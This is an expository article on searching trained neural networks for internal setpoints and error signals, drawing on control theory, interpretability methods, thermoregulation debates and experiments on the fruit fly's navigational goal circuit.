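# Searching trained neural policies for internal setpoints and error signals

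## Feedback loops, trained policies and the tools for reading them

A setpoint is a value inside a control system that represents the state the system acts to bring about. In a thermostat, it is the temperature on the dial. The thermostat measures the room's temperature, compares it with the setpoint and switches the heating according to the difference. Engineers design these parts, and anyone with the wiring diagram can point to them. Neural networks that steer robots, play games or fix software also bring about particular states of the world, often despite obstacles, but they are produced by training, and no diagram names their parts. Finding out whether such a network contains a setpoint, and a signal for the distance from it, is a task for interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies what goes on inside trained networks.

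### The loop in a cruise control

*Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2006) defines feedback as a situation in which two systems influence each other. In a car under cruise control, the controller changes how hard the engine drives the car, which changes the speed, and the speed affects the controller, forming a closed loop. If the wire from the speed sensor is cut, the loop is open, and the controller can no longer respond to the car's speed.

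Suppose the driver asks for 100 km/h. That number is the setpoint, or reference value, r. The sensor's reading is the perceived state, p, and the true speed is the controlled variable. The two can differ. A sensor that counts turns of the drive shaft reads too high on a car with undersized wheels, so the controller holds the reading at 100 while the car goes slower. The comparator subtracts p from r to produce the error signal. Hills and headwinds are disturbances, which would change the speed if the controller did nothing. The controller has no sensor for hills and reacts only to the loss of speed.

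The simplest rule for turning error into action is the proportional rule:

u = K(r − p)

Here u is the engine's push and K is the gain, which sets how strongly the controller reacts to an error. In an invented example, air drag cancels one unit of push for every km/h of speed, with r = 100 and K = 9. On a flat road the car settles where push equals drag, so 9(100 − p) = p, which gives 90 km/h. A hill that cancels another 50 units slows the car to 85 km/h. If the driver had kept the push fixed at 90 units, the same hill would have slowed it to 40 km/h. With K = 99, the car settles at 99 km/h on the flat and 98.5 km/h on the hill.

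The car does not settle at 100 in any of these cases. Its operating point differs from the setpoint because the proportional rule produces a push only while some error remains. Practical controllers therefore add a second term that grows with the accumulated error, the "proportional plus integral" scheme in Caltech's *Cruise control*. Drivers can feel the effect of this term. Åström and Murray describe the car slowing on a climb, gradually recovering, and overshooting a little at the top. When the car is back at a steady 100, the error signal is zero and the accumulated term supplies the push, so observing a change in the error signal requires disturbing the car. An engineer also can't raise the gain without limit, because feedback that reacts too strongly or too late can make a system oscillate.

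The idea that purpose works through feedback dates from the Second World War, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that the device was not a success, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as closing the gap between the present state and a goal. With the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the two then wrote the founding essay of cybernetics, *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943), which holds that "all purposeful behavior may be considered to require negative feed-back", meaning feedback that reduces the error. The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby used related ideas to explain how a nervous system adapts. William Powers, a medical physicist whose papers are collected in Powers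 (1989), made the loop into a general psychology in which people and animals act to keep their perceptions near internal reference values. Neither an animal nor a trained network has a dial that shows its reference values. Researchers have to infer an animal's by gently disturbing things and watching which of them it defends, but they can record every number inside a trained network.

### How a policy comes about

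A policy is the function that turns an agent's observations into its next action. Here it is a neural network, which consists of many layers of arithmetic whose results depend on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. In reinforcement learning, the network starts out acting more or less at random. Researchers write a rule that scores what happens, and this score is called the reward. The training program then adjusts the weights slightly so that actions that led to more reward become more likely in similar situations. It repeats this over a very large number of attempts.

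Suppose an agent earns one point whenever it reaches a piece of cheese in a maze. Its programmers write the reward rule and the procedure for adjusting the weights, but they don't write a target into the policy. The reward rule is part of the training program, and the finished policy can run without it. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". A network that reliably reaches the cheese might encode the cheese's position and compare it with the agent's own, or it might have learned a separate habit for each kind of junction. If both kinds of network reach the cheese equally fast in the training mazes, they earn the same reward, and nothing in the training procedure favours the one with a setpoint.

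Language models raise the same uncertainty in a different way. A language model is a network trained to continue text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers usually follow this with reinforcement learning on tasks. The model becomes an agent when a surrounding program carries out some of what it writes and adds the result to its input. If the agent is asked to repair software, for example, the model writes an edit. The program applies the edit, runs the tests and returns the error message, and the model writes its next edit with that message in its input. The model's outputs change its later inputs, so the loop is closed, as it is in the car.

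But the system around the model closes the loop, so the loop's existence doesn't show whether anything inside the model acts as a comparator. The goal may exist only as an instruction at the top of the text, which the model processes again at every step, and the corrections may come from learned associations between particular error messages and particular repairs.

### What there is to look at

A network's activations are the numbers it computes from a given input. Because activations change with the input, while weights stay fixed after training, activations are the natural place to look for a perceived state or an error signal. A setpoint that never changes could also be stored in the weights.

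Agents that take images as input often use a convolutional network, which slides small pattern detectors across the image. Each detector produces a grid of activations, called a channel, with high values where its pattern occurs. In a maze agent, one channel might have high values along the walls and another at the cheese. Deeper layers tend to detect more complex patterns. In AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012, researchers found edge detectors in the early layers and increasingly complex detectors in later ones.

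Most language models are transformers. For each token, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, and each layer reads from this list and adds to it. The list at any layer is the token's starting values plus everything earlier layers have added, so a researcher can examine what each component contributed.

Some of those components, the attention heads, carry information from one token's position to another. A well-studied pair of heads continues repeated sequences. Given the text A B C A B, the first head copies a trace of each token into the position after it, so the position of C carries a trace of B. At the second B, a head in a later layer attends to the position with that trace and uses the C there to predict the next token.

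Single activations are hard to read, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder tries to untangle them. It is a second network, trained to rebuild the activations h from a much longer list of features z while keeping most of that list at zero; in the standard version training minimises

‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where D turns the features back into activations and λ sets the price of using many features at once. One feature might then respond only to street names, and researchers label it by looking at the passages where its value is highest. The method has well-known faults. Barez and colleagues report that in a poorly tuned autoencoder between 10 and 50 per cent of the features can be dead, meaning that they almost never respond to anything, while others duplicate each other. If no feature for a goal turns up, that is weak evidence that the network has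 none.

### Reading a quantity and showing that it matters

A probe is a small model trained to predict a quantity from a network's activations. To test whether a maze agent encodes its distance from the cheese, a researcher records the activations and the true distance at thousands of moments, fits a formula such as w·h + b to most of these records, and checks its predictions on the rest.

A good fit shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. For example, if a driving network's camera picture includes the dashboard clock, a probe may recover the time of day even though the network steers the same way at any hour. The information may be a leftover that no later layer uses, or the probe may have picked up something merely correlated with the quantity. A sufficiently flexible probe can even compute the quantity itself. One safeguard against this is to train the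 same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels and see how much better it does on the real ones, though this doesn't test whether the network uses the information.

An extra difficulty in finding an error signal is that a linear probe can read r − p from a network's activations even if the network never performs that subtraction. If one linear probe reads r and another reads p from the same activations, subtracting the second probe from the first gives a linear probe for r − p.

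Researchers test whether a network's behaviour depends on information in its activations by changing those activations and observing the behaviour. In activation patching, also called resampling, they run the network on two inputs and copy some activations from one run into the other. Suppose the cheese is to the left in the first maze and to the right in the second. If copying a single channel from the second run makes the agent in the first maze turn right, that channel carries something that affects the turn. Researchers usually measure the effect as the difference in a score, such as the probability of turning left, between the original run and the patched one.

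Ablation removes a part's contribution, usually by setting its activations to zero or to their average value. If an agent without a certain channel walks past the cheese, the channel contributed to finding it, though the damage may be general and have little to do with cheese. A finer version removes only the direction w that a probe has found:

h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

If ablating part of a network changes nothing, the network may still have been using that part, since other parts can carry the same information.

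Steering means adding a chosen vector to the activations, or setting some of them by hand. Researchers often compute the vector by averaging the activations under each of two conditions and taking the difference. For example, they have compared requests that a chat model refuses with requests that it answers. Adding the resulting vector pushes the model towards refusal, and suppressing that direction makes it comply. Barez and colleagues treat such results only as evidence of causal influence, because the added vector can work through unintended pathways and may fail on other inputs. In the car example, an intervention that increases speed may have raised the setpoint from 100 to 120, or it may only have opened the throttle.

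### Why people look for setpoints

If a network held its goal as a separate value, people could read that value before deploying the network and change it without retraining. The best-known proposal of this kind is *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (Wentworth, 2022), a post on an online forum for AI safety research. Wentworth suggests finding the network's internal concept for whatever its designers want it to pursue, finding the internal process that searches for ways to reach a target, and rewiring that process to target that concept. He argues that this would remove the inner alignment problem, the risk that training leaves a network with a different goal from the one its designers trained it for. The designers would still have to choose the right goal.

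The plan assumes that the network forms concepts close enough to human ones, and that it contains a search process which accepts different targets. Commenters on the post mainly doubted the second assumption. Stockfish, a leading chess engine, does search, but its speed comes from rules of thumb about which positions lead to a win. If its goal were instead to hold as many pawns as possible, those rules and its table of solved endgames would lose their value. Wentworth replied to a similar objection that some shortcuts depend on the environment and hardly at all on the goal. For example, straight-line distance in a maze is a useful guide to any destination. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* questions the first assumption, arguing that the concepts people care about may exist inside a network and still be very fuzzy.

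A feedback loop can be much simpler than Wentworth's search process. A cruise control evaluates no plans, but its target is easy to change because it uses the same subtraction and gain at 80 km/h as at 100. The chess engine has powerful search but no target that can be changed this easily. Training could produce either kind of network, or a mixture of the two, and a network's training reward is weak evidence of which kind it is.

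## What a policy's behaviour can and cannot show about a setpoint

If the training reward doesn't show whether a network contains a setpoint, a researcher can still disturb the network's environment and observe how the network responds. William Powers developed this into a procedure for studying animals, the test for the controlled variable, and it works just as well on a trained policy. The test can show which quantity a system holds steady and how firmly, but not whether the system contains a target value, because some systems hold a quantity steady without one.

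### The test for the controlled variable

Powers, Abbott and colleagues (2011), in *Perceptual Control Theory*, and Marken (2009), in *You Say You Had a Revolution*, describe the same steps. The researcher guesses which variable the system might be controlling and finds a disturbance, an outside influence that should change that variable. The researcher uses knowledge of the surroundings to predict how far the variable would move if nothing opposed the disturbance, then applies it and compares the result with the prediction. If the variable moves as far as predicted, the system isn't controlling it, and the researcher tries another guess, as *To Mix or Not To Mix* spells out. If the variable hardly moves, and the system's own actions account for the difference, the researcher keeps the guess and tries other disturbances. A variable that stays steady without a disturbance is weak evidence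 of control, because an uncontrolled variable also stays steady when nothing acts on it.

Take a system whose perceived state is the sum of its own action and a disturbance, p = u + d, and which acts by the proportional rule u = K(r − p), with r = 20 and K = 9. Substituting the rule into the first equation gives

p = (Kr + d) / (1 + K)

Without a disturbance, p rests at 18. When d = 5, p rises only to 18.5, because the action falls from 18 to 13.5. If the action had stayed at 18, p would have risen to 23. The disturbance therefore has a tenth of its unopposed effect. This fraction equals 1/(1 + K), so the experiment also shows that the gain K is 9.

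In a standard example, someone watching a beaver build a dam might guess that it is trying to silence the running water. Powers and colleagues cite a study in which researchers played the sound of rushing water through a loudspeaker, and the beavers piled mud on it. Marken also cites the study but cautions that nobody has run the full test on dam building, though the observations suggest that beavers control the noise along with other variables. The beavers might also have piled on mud because they control the water level and treat the noise as a sign of a leak. A silent leak would distinguish these explanations. Similarly, a policy that keeps a robot two metres from a brick wall may be controlling either the distance or the apparent size of the bricks in its camera image. A wall with smaller bricks would distinguish the two, because a robot that controls apparent size would move closer.

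Ordinary correlations can mislead about which variable a policy is controlling. In a demonstration by Powers and colleagues, three nearly unrelated disturbances make a ball on a screen drift sideways, change shape and rock. The participant has one slider that affects all three aspects equally, and uses it to hold one of them steady for a minute. The slider's position correlates best with the two aspects the participant is ignoring. The chosen aspect barely varies because the slider cancels the disturbance to it, and those same slider movements change the other two.

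The strength of a reaction is also weak evidence about the system itself. In Marken's example, a cyclist squeezes the brakes harder on a wet road because the road has changed. In the numerical example, if each unit of action had half its effect on p, the same rule would change the action by 8.2 units instead of 4.5 in response to the same disturbance.

Marken also warns that data on stimuli and responses alone can't show whether there is a loop. A rule that measured the disturbance directly and computed u = 18 − 0.9d would reproduce the numbers above, 18 and then 13.5, without ever measuring p. It would fail only against an influence its sensor for d missed. A trained policy may likewise meet just a few kinds of disturbance in training and learn a separate response to each, so resistance to a kind that never occurred in training is much better evidence of a loop.

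### The same behaviour without a stored target

Multiplied out, the rule u = 9(20 − p) becomes

u = 180 − 9p

A unit in a neural network typically computes a weighted sum of its inputs and adds a constant bias. A single unit with a weight of −9 and a bias of 180 can therefore control this system. Neither parameter is 20, and the unit doesn't subtract a reading from a target. Yet it gives the same action as the original rule for every value of p, so no disturbance can make them behave differently.

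An observer can divide 180 by 9 and recover the 20, but only by assuming that the action should be zero when the error is zero. The rule u = 18 + 9(18 − p) is the same function, written with a setpoint of 18, a constant push of 18 and zero error at rest. Behaviour determines the gain and the operating point, 18, but the setpoint depends on how the observer writes the formula.

Changing the controller's parts instead of its surroundings reveals the difference. If a controller stores a target of 20 and a gain of 9 separately, lowering the gain to 8 moves the resting value from 18 to about 17.8. In the single unit, changing the weight from −9 to −8 moves the resting value from 18 to 20. With the weight left at −9, raising the bias from 180 to 190 moves it from 18 to 19. So a researcher who finds one number inside a network that shifts its resting value hasn't necessarily found a stored target.

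Behaviour can show more about a setpoint when the target varies. In the hierarchy that Powers and colleagues propose for the nervous system, higher control systems set the reference values of lower ones. The brain can move a limb despite the spinal reflexes that resist movement, because it changes the value those reflexes maintain. A system whose target changes must receive or remember something that distinguishes one target from another. In the fly's compass circuit, for example, the goal direction can change while the fly's heading stays the same. A fixed bias can't distinguish between targets, but a system with a changing target might still use a separate habit for each one, with no shared comparison.

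### Watt's governor

Philosophers have argued over a physical version of the single-unit controller, James Watt's governor, which dates from the late 1780s and keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. The engine turns a vertical spindle with two hinged arms, each carrying a heavy ball. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing out and up, and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. When the engine slows, the arms drop and the valve opens.

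Tim van Gelder used Watt's governor in *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* (1995) to argue against the idea that intelligent behaviour must involve computing with internal representations. He imagined a computational governor that measures the engine's speed, compares it with the desired speed, calculates a correction and adjusts the valve. Watt's governor does the same job without any of these steps. According to van Gelder, its arm angle doesn't represent the engine's speed. The angle and the speed continuously determine each other, and equations for how they change together explain the device completely.

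William Bechtel replied in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* (1998) that the arm angle does represent the speed, because it carries information about the speed that the valve uses to let in the right amount of steam. On his view, an explanation that left this out would not show why the linkage regulates anything.

Bechtel's reply is convincing about the governor's perceived state, the arm angle, but it doesn't identify a setpoint. The speed at which the engine settles depends on the weight of the balls, the length of the arms and the way the linkage meets the valve, and no single part stands for the desired speed. Lengthening a rod in the linkage would change the speed, as raising the bias from 180 to 190 did, but so would changing the weight of the balls. The governor also leaves an error, as the proportional rule does. A heavier load needs more steam, so the valve must stay further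 open. This requires the arms to hang lower, which they do only at a lower speed.

### Body temperature

Physiologists disagree about whether the human body has a stored target temperature. In the traditional account, a brain region, roughly the front of the hypothalamus, acts as a thermostat and triggers shivering or sweating as needed. Imeri writes in *Thermoregulation as a non-unified system* (2017) that he taught medical students this account until he read Andrej Romanovsky, who proposes "independent thermoeffector loops, each having its own afferent and efferent branches", meaning that each response has its own incoming and outgoing nerve pathways. Narrowing the blood vessels in the skin uses little energy and starts after a small drop in temperature, while shivering uses more energy and starts after a larger drop. Nothing has to coordinate the two, because both respond to the same body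 temperature.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that sweating removes 10 units of heat for every degree above 37.0 °C, and shivering adds 10 units for every degree below 36.5 °C. If hot surroundings add 3 units, the body settles at 37.3 °C. If cold surroundings remove 3 units, it settles at 36.2 °C. The temperature stays within a narrow range, although neither loop contains a value for whole-body temperature. Imeri calls the result a balance point. Marino (2026), in *Homeothermy, microclimate and heat tolerance*, adds that this point moves with the body's condition. A dehydrated person may sweat less, and their heart may be unable to send enough blood to the skin, so the body settles at a higher temperature although nothing has reset a target.

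Fever is the strongest evidence for the older thermostat account. A patient whose temperature is rising shivers under a blanket, while a marathon runner at the same temperature sweats heavily. If the patient's setpoint has risen and the runner's hasn't, that explains why all the patient's responses change together. Romanovsky's account can also accommodate fever, since the illness may raise the thresholds of several loops at once. One raised setpoint and several raised thresholds would produce the same outward responses. To tell them apart, physiologists would have to change one internal signal and see whether every threshold moved with it.

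The two accounts also overlap. Marino rejects a single fixed target, but he allows that each response's threshold can count as a setpoint for that response. In his model, the brain combines temperature signals from several parts of the body.

*Population correlations do not support the existence of set points* (Fitzgerald and Bean, 2018) reports that the setpoint account was still dominant and tests it using calcium and glucose in the blood. Parathyroid hormone raises calcium. Fitzgerald and Bean argue that if people have different calcium setpoints, those with higher setpoints must have higher hormone levels to reach them, so calcium and the hormone should rise together across a population. Insulin lowers glucose, so those two should move in opposite directions. The paper collects ten correlations from published studies, and all ten have the opposite sign to the one predicted, although two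 are not statistically significant.

The prediction is sound for a controller that reaches its setpoint exactly, but a proportional controller can produce a positive or negative correlation between p and u. If people differ only in their target r, then p and u both equal 0.9r and rise together. If everyone has a target of 20 but people differ in a constant disturbance, one person can have p = 18 and u = 18 while another has p = 18.5 and u = 13.5, so the correlation is negative. The data therefore count against exact regulation to personal setpoints, but they don't rule out a stored setpoint in a loop with modest gain.

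### What the leftover error reveals about memory

The error that remains after a disturbance does carry information about a controller's structure, though the information concerns memory. Call a policy memoryless if its action depends only on its current input, and let that input be p alone, so that u = f(p) for some function f, however complicated. Suppose that under two different constant disturbances, d₁ and d₂, the system came to rest exactly at the target r. Then

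r = f(r) + d₁ and r = f(r) + d₂

which forces d₁ and d₂ to be equal. A memoryless policy can therefore hit its target exactly under at most one value of a disturbance that it doesn't observe. Training can make the leftover error small by making f steep, but can't remove it for every disturbance. Supplying r as a second input doesn't help, because the same argument applies to each fixed r.

The argument no longer applies if the policy has another input that reveals the disturbance, or if it has a memory. The simplest useful memory is a running sum of the error, like the accumulated term in the cruise control:

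x(next) = x + k(r − p), with u = x

This controller uses what engineers call integral action. It can rest only when x stops changing, which requires p = r. With r = 20 and k = 0.5, it starts at rest with x = 20. A disturbance of 5 pushes p to 25. Over the following steps, p falls to 22.5, 21.25 and so on towards 20, while x falls towards 15.

Even exact regulation doesn't imply a stored target, because the setpoint can be combined with the gain into a single constant, as it was in the proportional rule. The update x(next) = x + 0.5(20 − p) is the same as x(next) = x + 10 − 0.5p, which doesn't contain 20. If the error settles to zero under many hidden disturbances, that is evidence that the controller accumulates something. The accumulated quantity stops changing at p = 20, but no component needs to hold the value 20.

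Neural networks can keep a running sum of the error if they have recurrent connections, which feed some of a network's activations back to it at the next step. In *Your PID Is Already a Neural Network*, Félix-Arredondo, Astengo-Noguez and Ucan-Puc (2026) restate a classical fact in these terms: the PID controller, the standard industrial controller, which responds to the present error, its running sum and its rate of change, is exactly a recurrent network with two memory values and three trainable weights. Their network receives the error as an input, so the comparison with the setpoint happens outside it. They also prove that an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, can't integrate a persistent error forever because its outputs are bounded. It can still learn to do so over the periods it trains on.

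### The internal model principle

Integral action is the simplest case of the internal model principle. According to this principle, a controller that can regulate against a whole class of disturbances contains, under suitable assumptions, a model of the system that produces them. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) begins with an old slogan of cybernetics, that "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". The principle is related to this slogan but more exact.

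The version that Baltieri and colleagues analyse has three components. The environment evolves independently of the other two and produces the disturbances. The plant, which is the thing being controlled, responds to both the environment and the controller. The controller receives only the state of the plant. The principle assumes perfect control, meaning that from any starting state the whole system eventually enters a set of target states and never leaves it. It also assumes that the controller's state then evolves as if the controller had no inputs. They consider a fourth assumption, used in the standard proofs, difficult to motivate.

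In the narrow sense used here, one system models another if every state of the second corresponds to a state of the first, and the correspondence still holds after both systems advance one time step. Many states of the second can correspond to the same state of the first. For example, the minute hand of a clock models the whole clock because its next position depends only on its current one and matches the clock's next state with the hour left out.

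By this definition, the integrator's "model of the environment" is one number that stays constant once the error is zero. It then follows x(next) = x, the same rule as a constant disturbance, d(next) = d, and its value of 15 corresponds to the disturbance of 5. To cancel a disturbance that rises and falls at a fixed frequency, a controller would need an internal oscillation at that frequency.

The principle doesn't imply a stored setpoint, because the target states are part of the problem statement and the controller needs no component that represents them. It doesn't imply a detailed model of the world either. Baltieri and colleagues show that an internal model in this sense corresponds to a very simple kind of Bayesian reasoner, whose expectations change over time but never in response to what it observes. The conclusion also becomes empty if success only requires staying close to the target.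 For example, if any value of p within 2 of the target 20 counts as success, the single unit u = 180 − 9p succeeds without memory for every constant disturbance from 0 to 5. A controller without memory has only one state, and the definition of a model includes this as a trivial case.

When a trained policy cancels a changing, unobserved disturbance almost perfectly, the principle gives a reason to look for activations that follow the disturbance over time.

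### What trained controllers do

Controllers trained by reinforcement learning often settle near their targets instead of on them. Weber, Schenke and Wallscheid (2022), in *Steady-State Error Compensation in Reference Tracking and Disturbance Rejection Problems*, attribute this to imperfect policies and limited training time, and note that most training algorithms favour networks without memory. They give the network a second set of outputs, which a separate component sums over time and adds to the action. In tests on an electric drive and a power-grid inverter, this cut the leftover error by up to 52 per cent. The method may not remove the error completely, because the sum stops growing when the second set of outputs reaches zero, and learned outputs may reach zero while the controller is still slightly off target.

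Whether such a controller is evidence of an internal comparator depends on its inputs. *Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Attitude Control of Fixed-Wing UAVs* (Bøhn, Coates and colleagues, 2021) describes a network that learned to hold a small drone at the roll and pitch angles requested by a pilot or autopilot. Its inputs included the two angles, the error in each and a running sum of each error. The comparator and integrator were therefore ordinary software outside the network. The sum kept only 99 per cent of its value at each step, so under a constant error it levelled off at 100 times that error. Such a sum behaves like extra gain, which shrinks the leftover error without eliminating it.

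The network showed no consistent error of this kind in the simulator, but in flight it consistently settled to one side of the requested angle. Bøhn and colleagues tried a sum that didn't decay, a slower decay, a separate integrator with learned gains, different rewards and training with added disturbances. Some of these changes reduced the error, but none removed it. They suspect that the network had adapted too closely to the simulator, and that the larger errors of real flight pushed its units to the limits of their range, where the running sum had little further effect. Estimating the error and shifting the requested angle by that amount, as a pilot would, worked.

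The reward is another reason not to equate the resting place with the target. For each angle, it was the same for any error up to 3 degrees, so training didn't directly favour an error of zero over one of 2 degrees. The drone also rolled more slowly to the left than to the right. The researchers traced this to the simulator, which overstated the twisting force of the propeller, so the network had learned to counteract a force that was weaker in reality. Compensation for a typical disturbance was built into its fixed weights, much as a setpoint is built into the rule 180 − 9p.

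A tokamak is a nuclear fusion device that confines hot plasma with magnetic coils. In *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023) trained policies to control one in Lausanne. Ten thousand times a second, the policy received 92 sensor readings and the target shape, position and electric current of the plasma, and set the voltages of 19 circuits. The original design received no error signals, so any comparison between target and measurements had to happen inside the network. Earlier policies of this design had controlled the plasma current with a marked bias. Tracey and colleagues explain that a network whose output depends only on its present inputs can't integrate error over time, so they added the average plasma-current error since the start of the run as an input. Across three training runs with this input and three without,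 it considerably reduced the bias in simulation but slightly increased errors in the plasma's shape. The original design is more interesting for interpretability, because the improved controller received part of the comparison from its designers.

*Learning Dynamics of RNNs in Closed-Loop Environments* (Ger and Barak, 2025) trains a recurrent network of 100 units to push a simulated mass along a line. Training penalises the network when the mass is away from position zero or moving. The network receives only the position, not a target or an error. It first learns to push back in proportion to the position. This reduces the penalty quickly but is unstable over longer periods, because the mass is still moving when it reaches zero and overshoots further on each swing. After a plateau, the network learns to infer the velocity from successive positions and uses it to damp the motion.

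The network never receives the velocity but estimates it internally, so this estimate is part of a perceived state. Because the target is zero, the position is already the error, up to its sign, and the rule u = −kp needs neither a bias nor a stored target. The task also has no outside disturbances that would require the network to learn integral action. Training the same network to bring the mass to rest at position 3 would force it to encode the target in some form, though a bias would be enough.

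### Language models asked to hold a quantity steady

The argument for a leftover error in memoryless controllers doesn't apply to a language model whose input contains the whole exchange so far. That input includes every earlier reading and action, so the model can in principle add up past errors or work out a hidden disturbance. A model that keeps to a target stated in its instructions has at least used that text, though it may do so through learned associations rather than by comparing readings with the target.

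Pihlakas and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can keep to a target over many steps. Their tasks, called *BioBlue*, were inspired by homeostasis, the body's regulation of quantities that are harmful when too high or too low. Some tasks ask a model to hold one quantity near a target, and others ask it to hold several at once. The models often did well at first and then changed. Sometimes they ignored the targets and kept increasing a quantity, or pursued one objective and neglected the rest. Once this started, they usually didn't recover. The same models succeeded to the end in some trials, so the failures weren't simple misunderstandings of the task.

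These models date from 2025 or earlier, so their failure rates are weak evidence about models of late 2026. The pattern still matters for how to run the test for the controlled variable, because a model might pass by correcting disturbances well in the first few steps, then stop controlling the same quantity later in the run. The researcher therefore has to repeat the disturbance throughout. A late failure is also hard to interpret from behaviour alone, because the target may no longer affect the model's activations, or it may still be present there without influencing the next action. Disturbing the surroundings can't distinguish these possibilities, but researchers can also disturb the activations and see whether the model recovers.

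## Tests for a setpoint inside a network, worked through on the fly's compass

Researchers who edit activations need to decide beforehand which results would count as evidence of a setpoint, because many edits change an agent's behavior without changing any setpoint. Five tests cover the parts of the control loop. Biologists have run some version of each on the fruit fly. They have traced a circuit in its brain that compares the direction the fly is facing with the direction it is trying to go.

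### Five tests

1. Separate encoding: the network encodes the target separately from the perceived state. A network passes if a researcher can read both values correctly at moments when they differ. It fails if the supposed target code is another copy of the present state. This mistake is easy to make, since a good controller keeps the two values close together.
2. Stability under disturbance: when something shifts the perceived state, the target code stays where it was. If the target code moves along with the perceived state, the network fails.
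3. Control of the resting place: editing the target code moves the place where behaviour settles, by the amount of the edit and from any starting point. An edit that only makes the agent faster, slower or clumsier is a fail.
4. Comparison: some signal downstream depends on the difference between target and perceived state, and changes sign when the state passes the target. A signal that follows only one of the two values fails.
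5. Correction: removing the difference signal stops the agent from correcting disturbances but leaves its other abilities intact, and injecting the signal makes the agent correct an error that doesn't exist. The network fails if corrections continue as before, or if the removal ruins everything the agent does.

No single test is enough. The bias in the rule u = 180 − 9p controls the resting place, although nothing in the rule stores the target. A network with a separate habit for each target can pass the tests for encoding, stability and resting place without any shared comparison. If a network only ever has one target, recordings can't show a separate code for it because the target never varies, so the researcher has to start with edits.

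### Two diagnostics

In the proportional rule u = K(r − p), raising the setpoint r by one unit and lowering the perceived state p by one unit both add K to the action. Raising r and p together therefore changes nothing:

f(r + 1, p + 1) = f(r, p)

Here f is the signal under test. Suppose an agent pushes with 4(10 − p) when its target is 10 and 9(20 − p) when its target is 20. An error of 2 produces a push of 8 in the first case and 18 in the second. The agent may have two separate habits, or one comparison followed by different gains. The researcher should therefore apply the check to the candidate error signal and not only to the final action. The researcher should also fix the units in advance by recording the target code while the agent pursues known targets. Otherwise, almost any number that affects the action could pass after rescaling.

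The other test distinguishes a shifted setpoint, which changes where the system settles, from a sustained push on its action. Raising a cruise control's setpoint produces a correction that fades as the car nears the new speed. Holding the throttle open keeps pushing the car, and its speed then depends on drag and hills.

A modest push added to a working loop can have the same effect on behaviour as a shifted setpoint, though. In the earlier system, p equals the action when there is no disturbance, and with r = 20 and K = 9 it rests at 18. Raising r to 25 moves the resting value to 22.5, and so does adding a constant 45 to the action. But the error signal, r − p, rests at 2.5 with the raised setpoint and at −2.5 with the added push, because the controller is then working against the push. Researchers should therefore record both the error signal and the behaviour after an edit.

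### The goal code in the fly

Hot and hungry flies often pick a seemingly arbitrary direction and walk in it for hundreds of body lengths. To study this, researchers hold a fly in place on an air-cushioned ball, surrounded by a screen that shows one bright bar. The bar moves as the fly turns, imitating the sun. If the researchers make the bar jump, the fly usually turns until the bar is back at the fly's preferred angle. Rockefeller University's *Fruit flies find their way by setting navigational goals*, an account of one laboratory's earlier experiments, reports that larger jumps produced harder turns. Heading therefore behaves like a controlled variable.

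A patch of activity, or bump, in the fly's EPG cells shows its perceived heading, moving around a ring as the fly turns. Mussells Pires, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Converting an allocentric goal into an egocentric steering signal*, found a second bump in the FC2 cells of a nearby region and asked whether it encodes the goal. Both bumps hold still while a fly walks straight, so steady walking can't distinguish a heading signal from a goal signal. The researchers therefore made the bar jump by 90° and froze it for two seconds. On average, the EPG bump moved by about 90°, while the FC2 bump didn't measurably move. The FC2 bump can move quickly at other times, so slowness doesn't explain this result.

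These averages come from 14 jumps for EPG and 17 for FC2, only 7 per cent of all trials. The researchers kept a trial only if the fly was on a straight run and later returned to its old heading, since a fly that had changed its goal should also move its goal bump. However, this rule favours trials in which the goal signal is likely to be stable. Without these two requirements, the researchers could use 59 per cent of the trials, and the results were generally the same.

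To edit the goal code, the researchers gave FC2 cells a light-sensitive protein and used a laser to place the bump at either of two sites about half the region's width apart. If the full width stands for 360°, the two sites should produce headings about 180° apart. In 16 flies, the average difference was 166°. Ten control flies without the protein showed no comparable switch between headings. The stimulated flies walked faster when they faced the predicted direction, and took longer to reach it if they started farther away. Both observations fit a shifted setpoint better than a constant push to one side. The researchers could predict the difference between the two headings but not the headings themselves, because each fly has its own offset between the bar and its internal compass.

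FC2 cells don't always encode a goal. Siliciano, Minni and colleagues (2026), in *A vector-based strategy for olfactory navigation in Drosophila*, recorded both bumps while flies followed the edge of a virtual ribbon of vinegar odour. When a fly was outside the ribbon, its FC2 bump began to point towards the edge several seconds before the fly turned that way, which is good evidence that the goal is encoded separately from the heading. But inside the odour, the FC2 bump followed the current heading. A researcher who ran the stability test only there would have wrongly concluded that these cells never encode a goal. The test could fail in the same way on a trained network that encodes its target only during part of a task.

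The FC2 cells may also express a goal that the fly stores elsewhere. Mussells Pires and colleagues sometimes saw the FC2 bump drift while the fly's longer-term course didn't seem to change. *Drosophila maintain a consistent navigational goal angle for days to weeks* (Weisman, Mohren and colleagues, 2025) reports that flies could resume the same direction after 12 hours of darkness. A memory that lasts this long is more plausibly stored in the strengths of connections than in continuous activity. An artificial network might similarly store a target in its weights, with the target appearing in the activations only when the network uses it. Editing those activations might then redirect the agent only while the researcher maintains the edit.

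### How shifted copies become a turn

The fly's brain compares heading with goal in 24 cells called PFL3 cells, which receive both signals. Half send their output to the right side of the brain and half to the left. More activity on the right produces a right turn.

The circuit turns two compass angles into a left or right command by using shifted copies of the heading. Let h be the heading and g the goal, both measured clockwise. According to *Transforming a head direction signal into a goal-oriented steering command* (Westeinde, Kellogg and colleagues, 2024), the right and left groups receive copies of the heading shifted by an angle s of 67.5° in opposite directions, and both groups receive the same goal. Heading and goal arrive as waves of activity across the row of cells, and each cell adds its two inputs.

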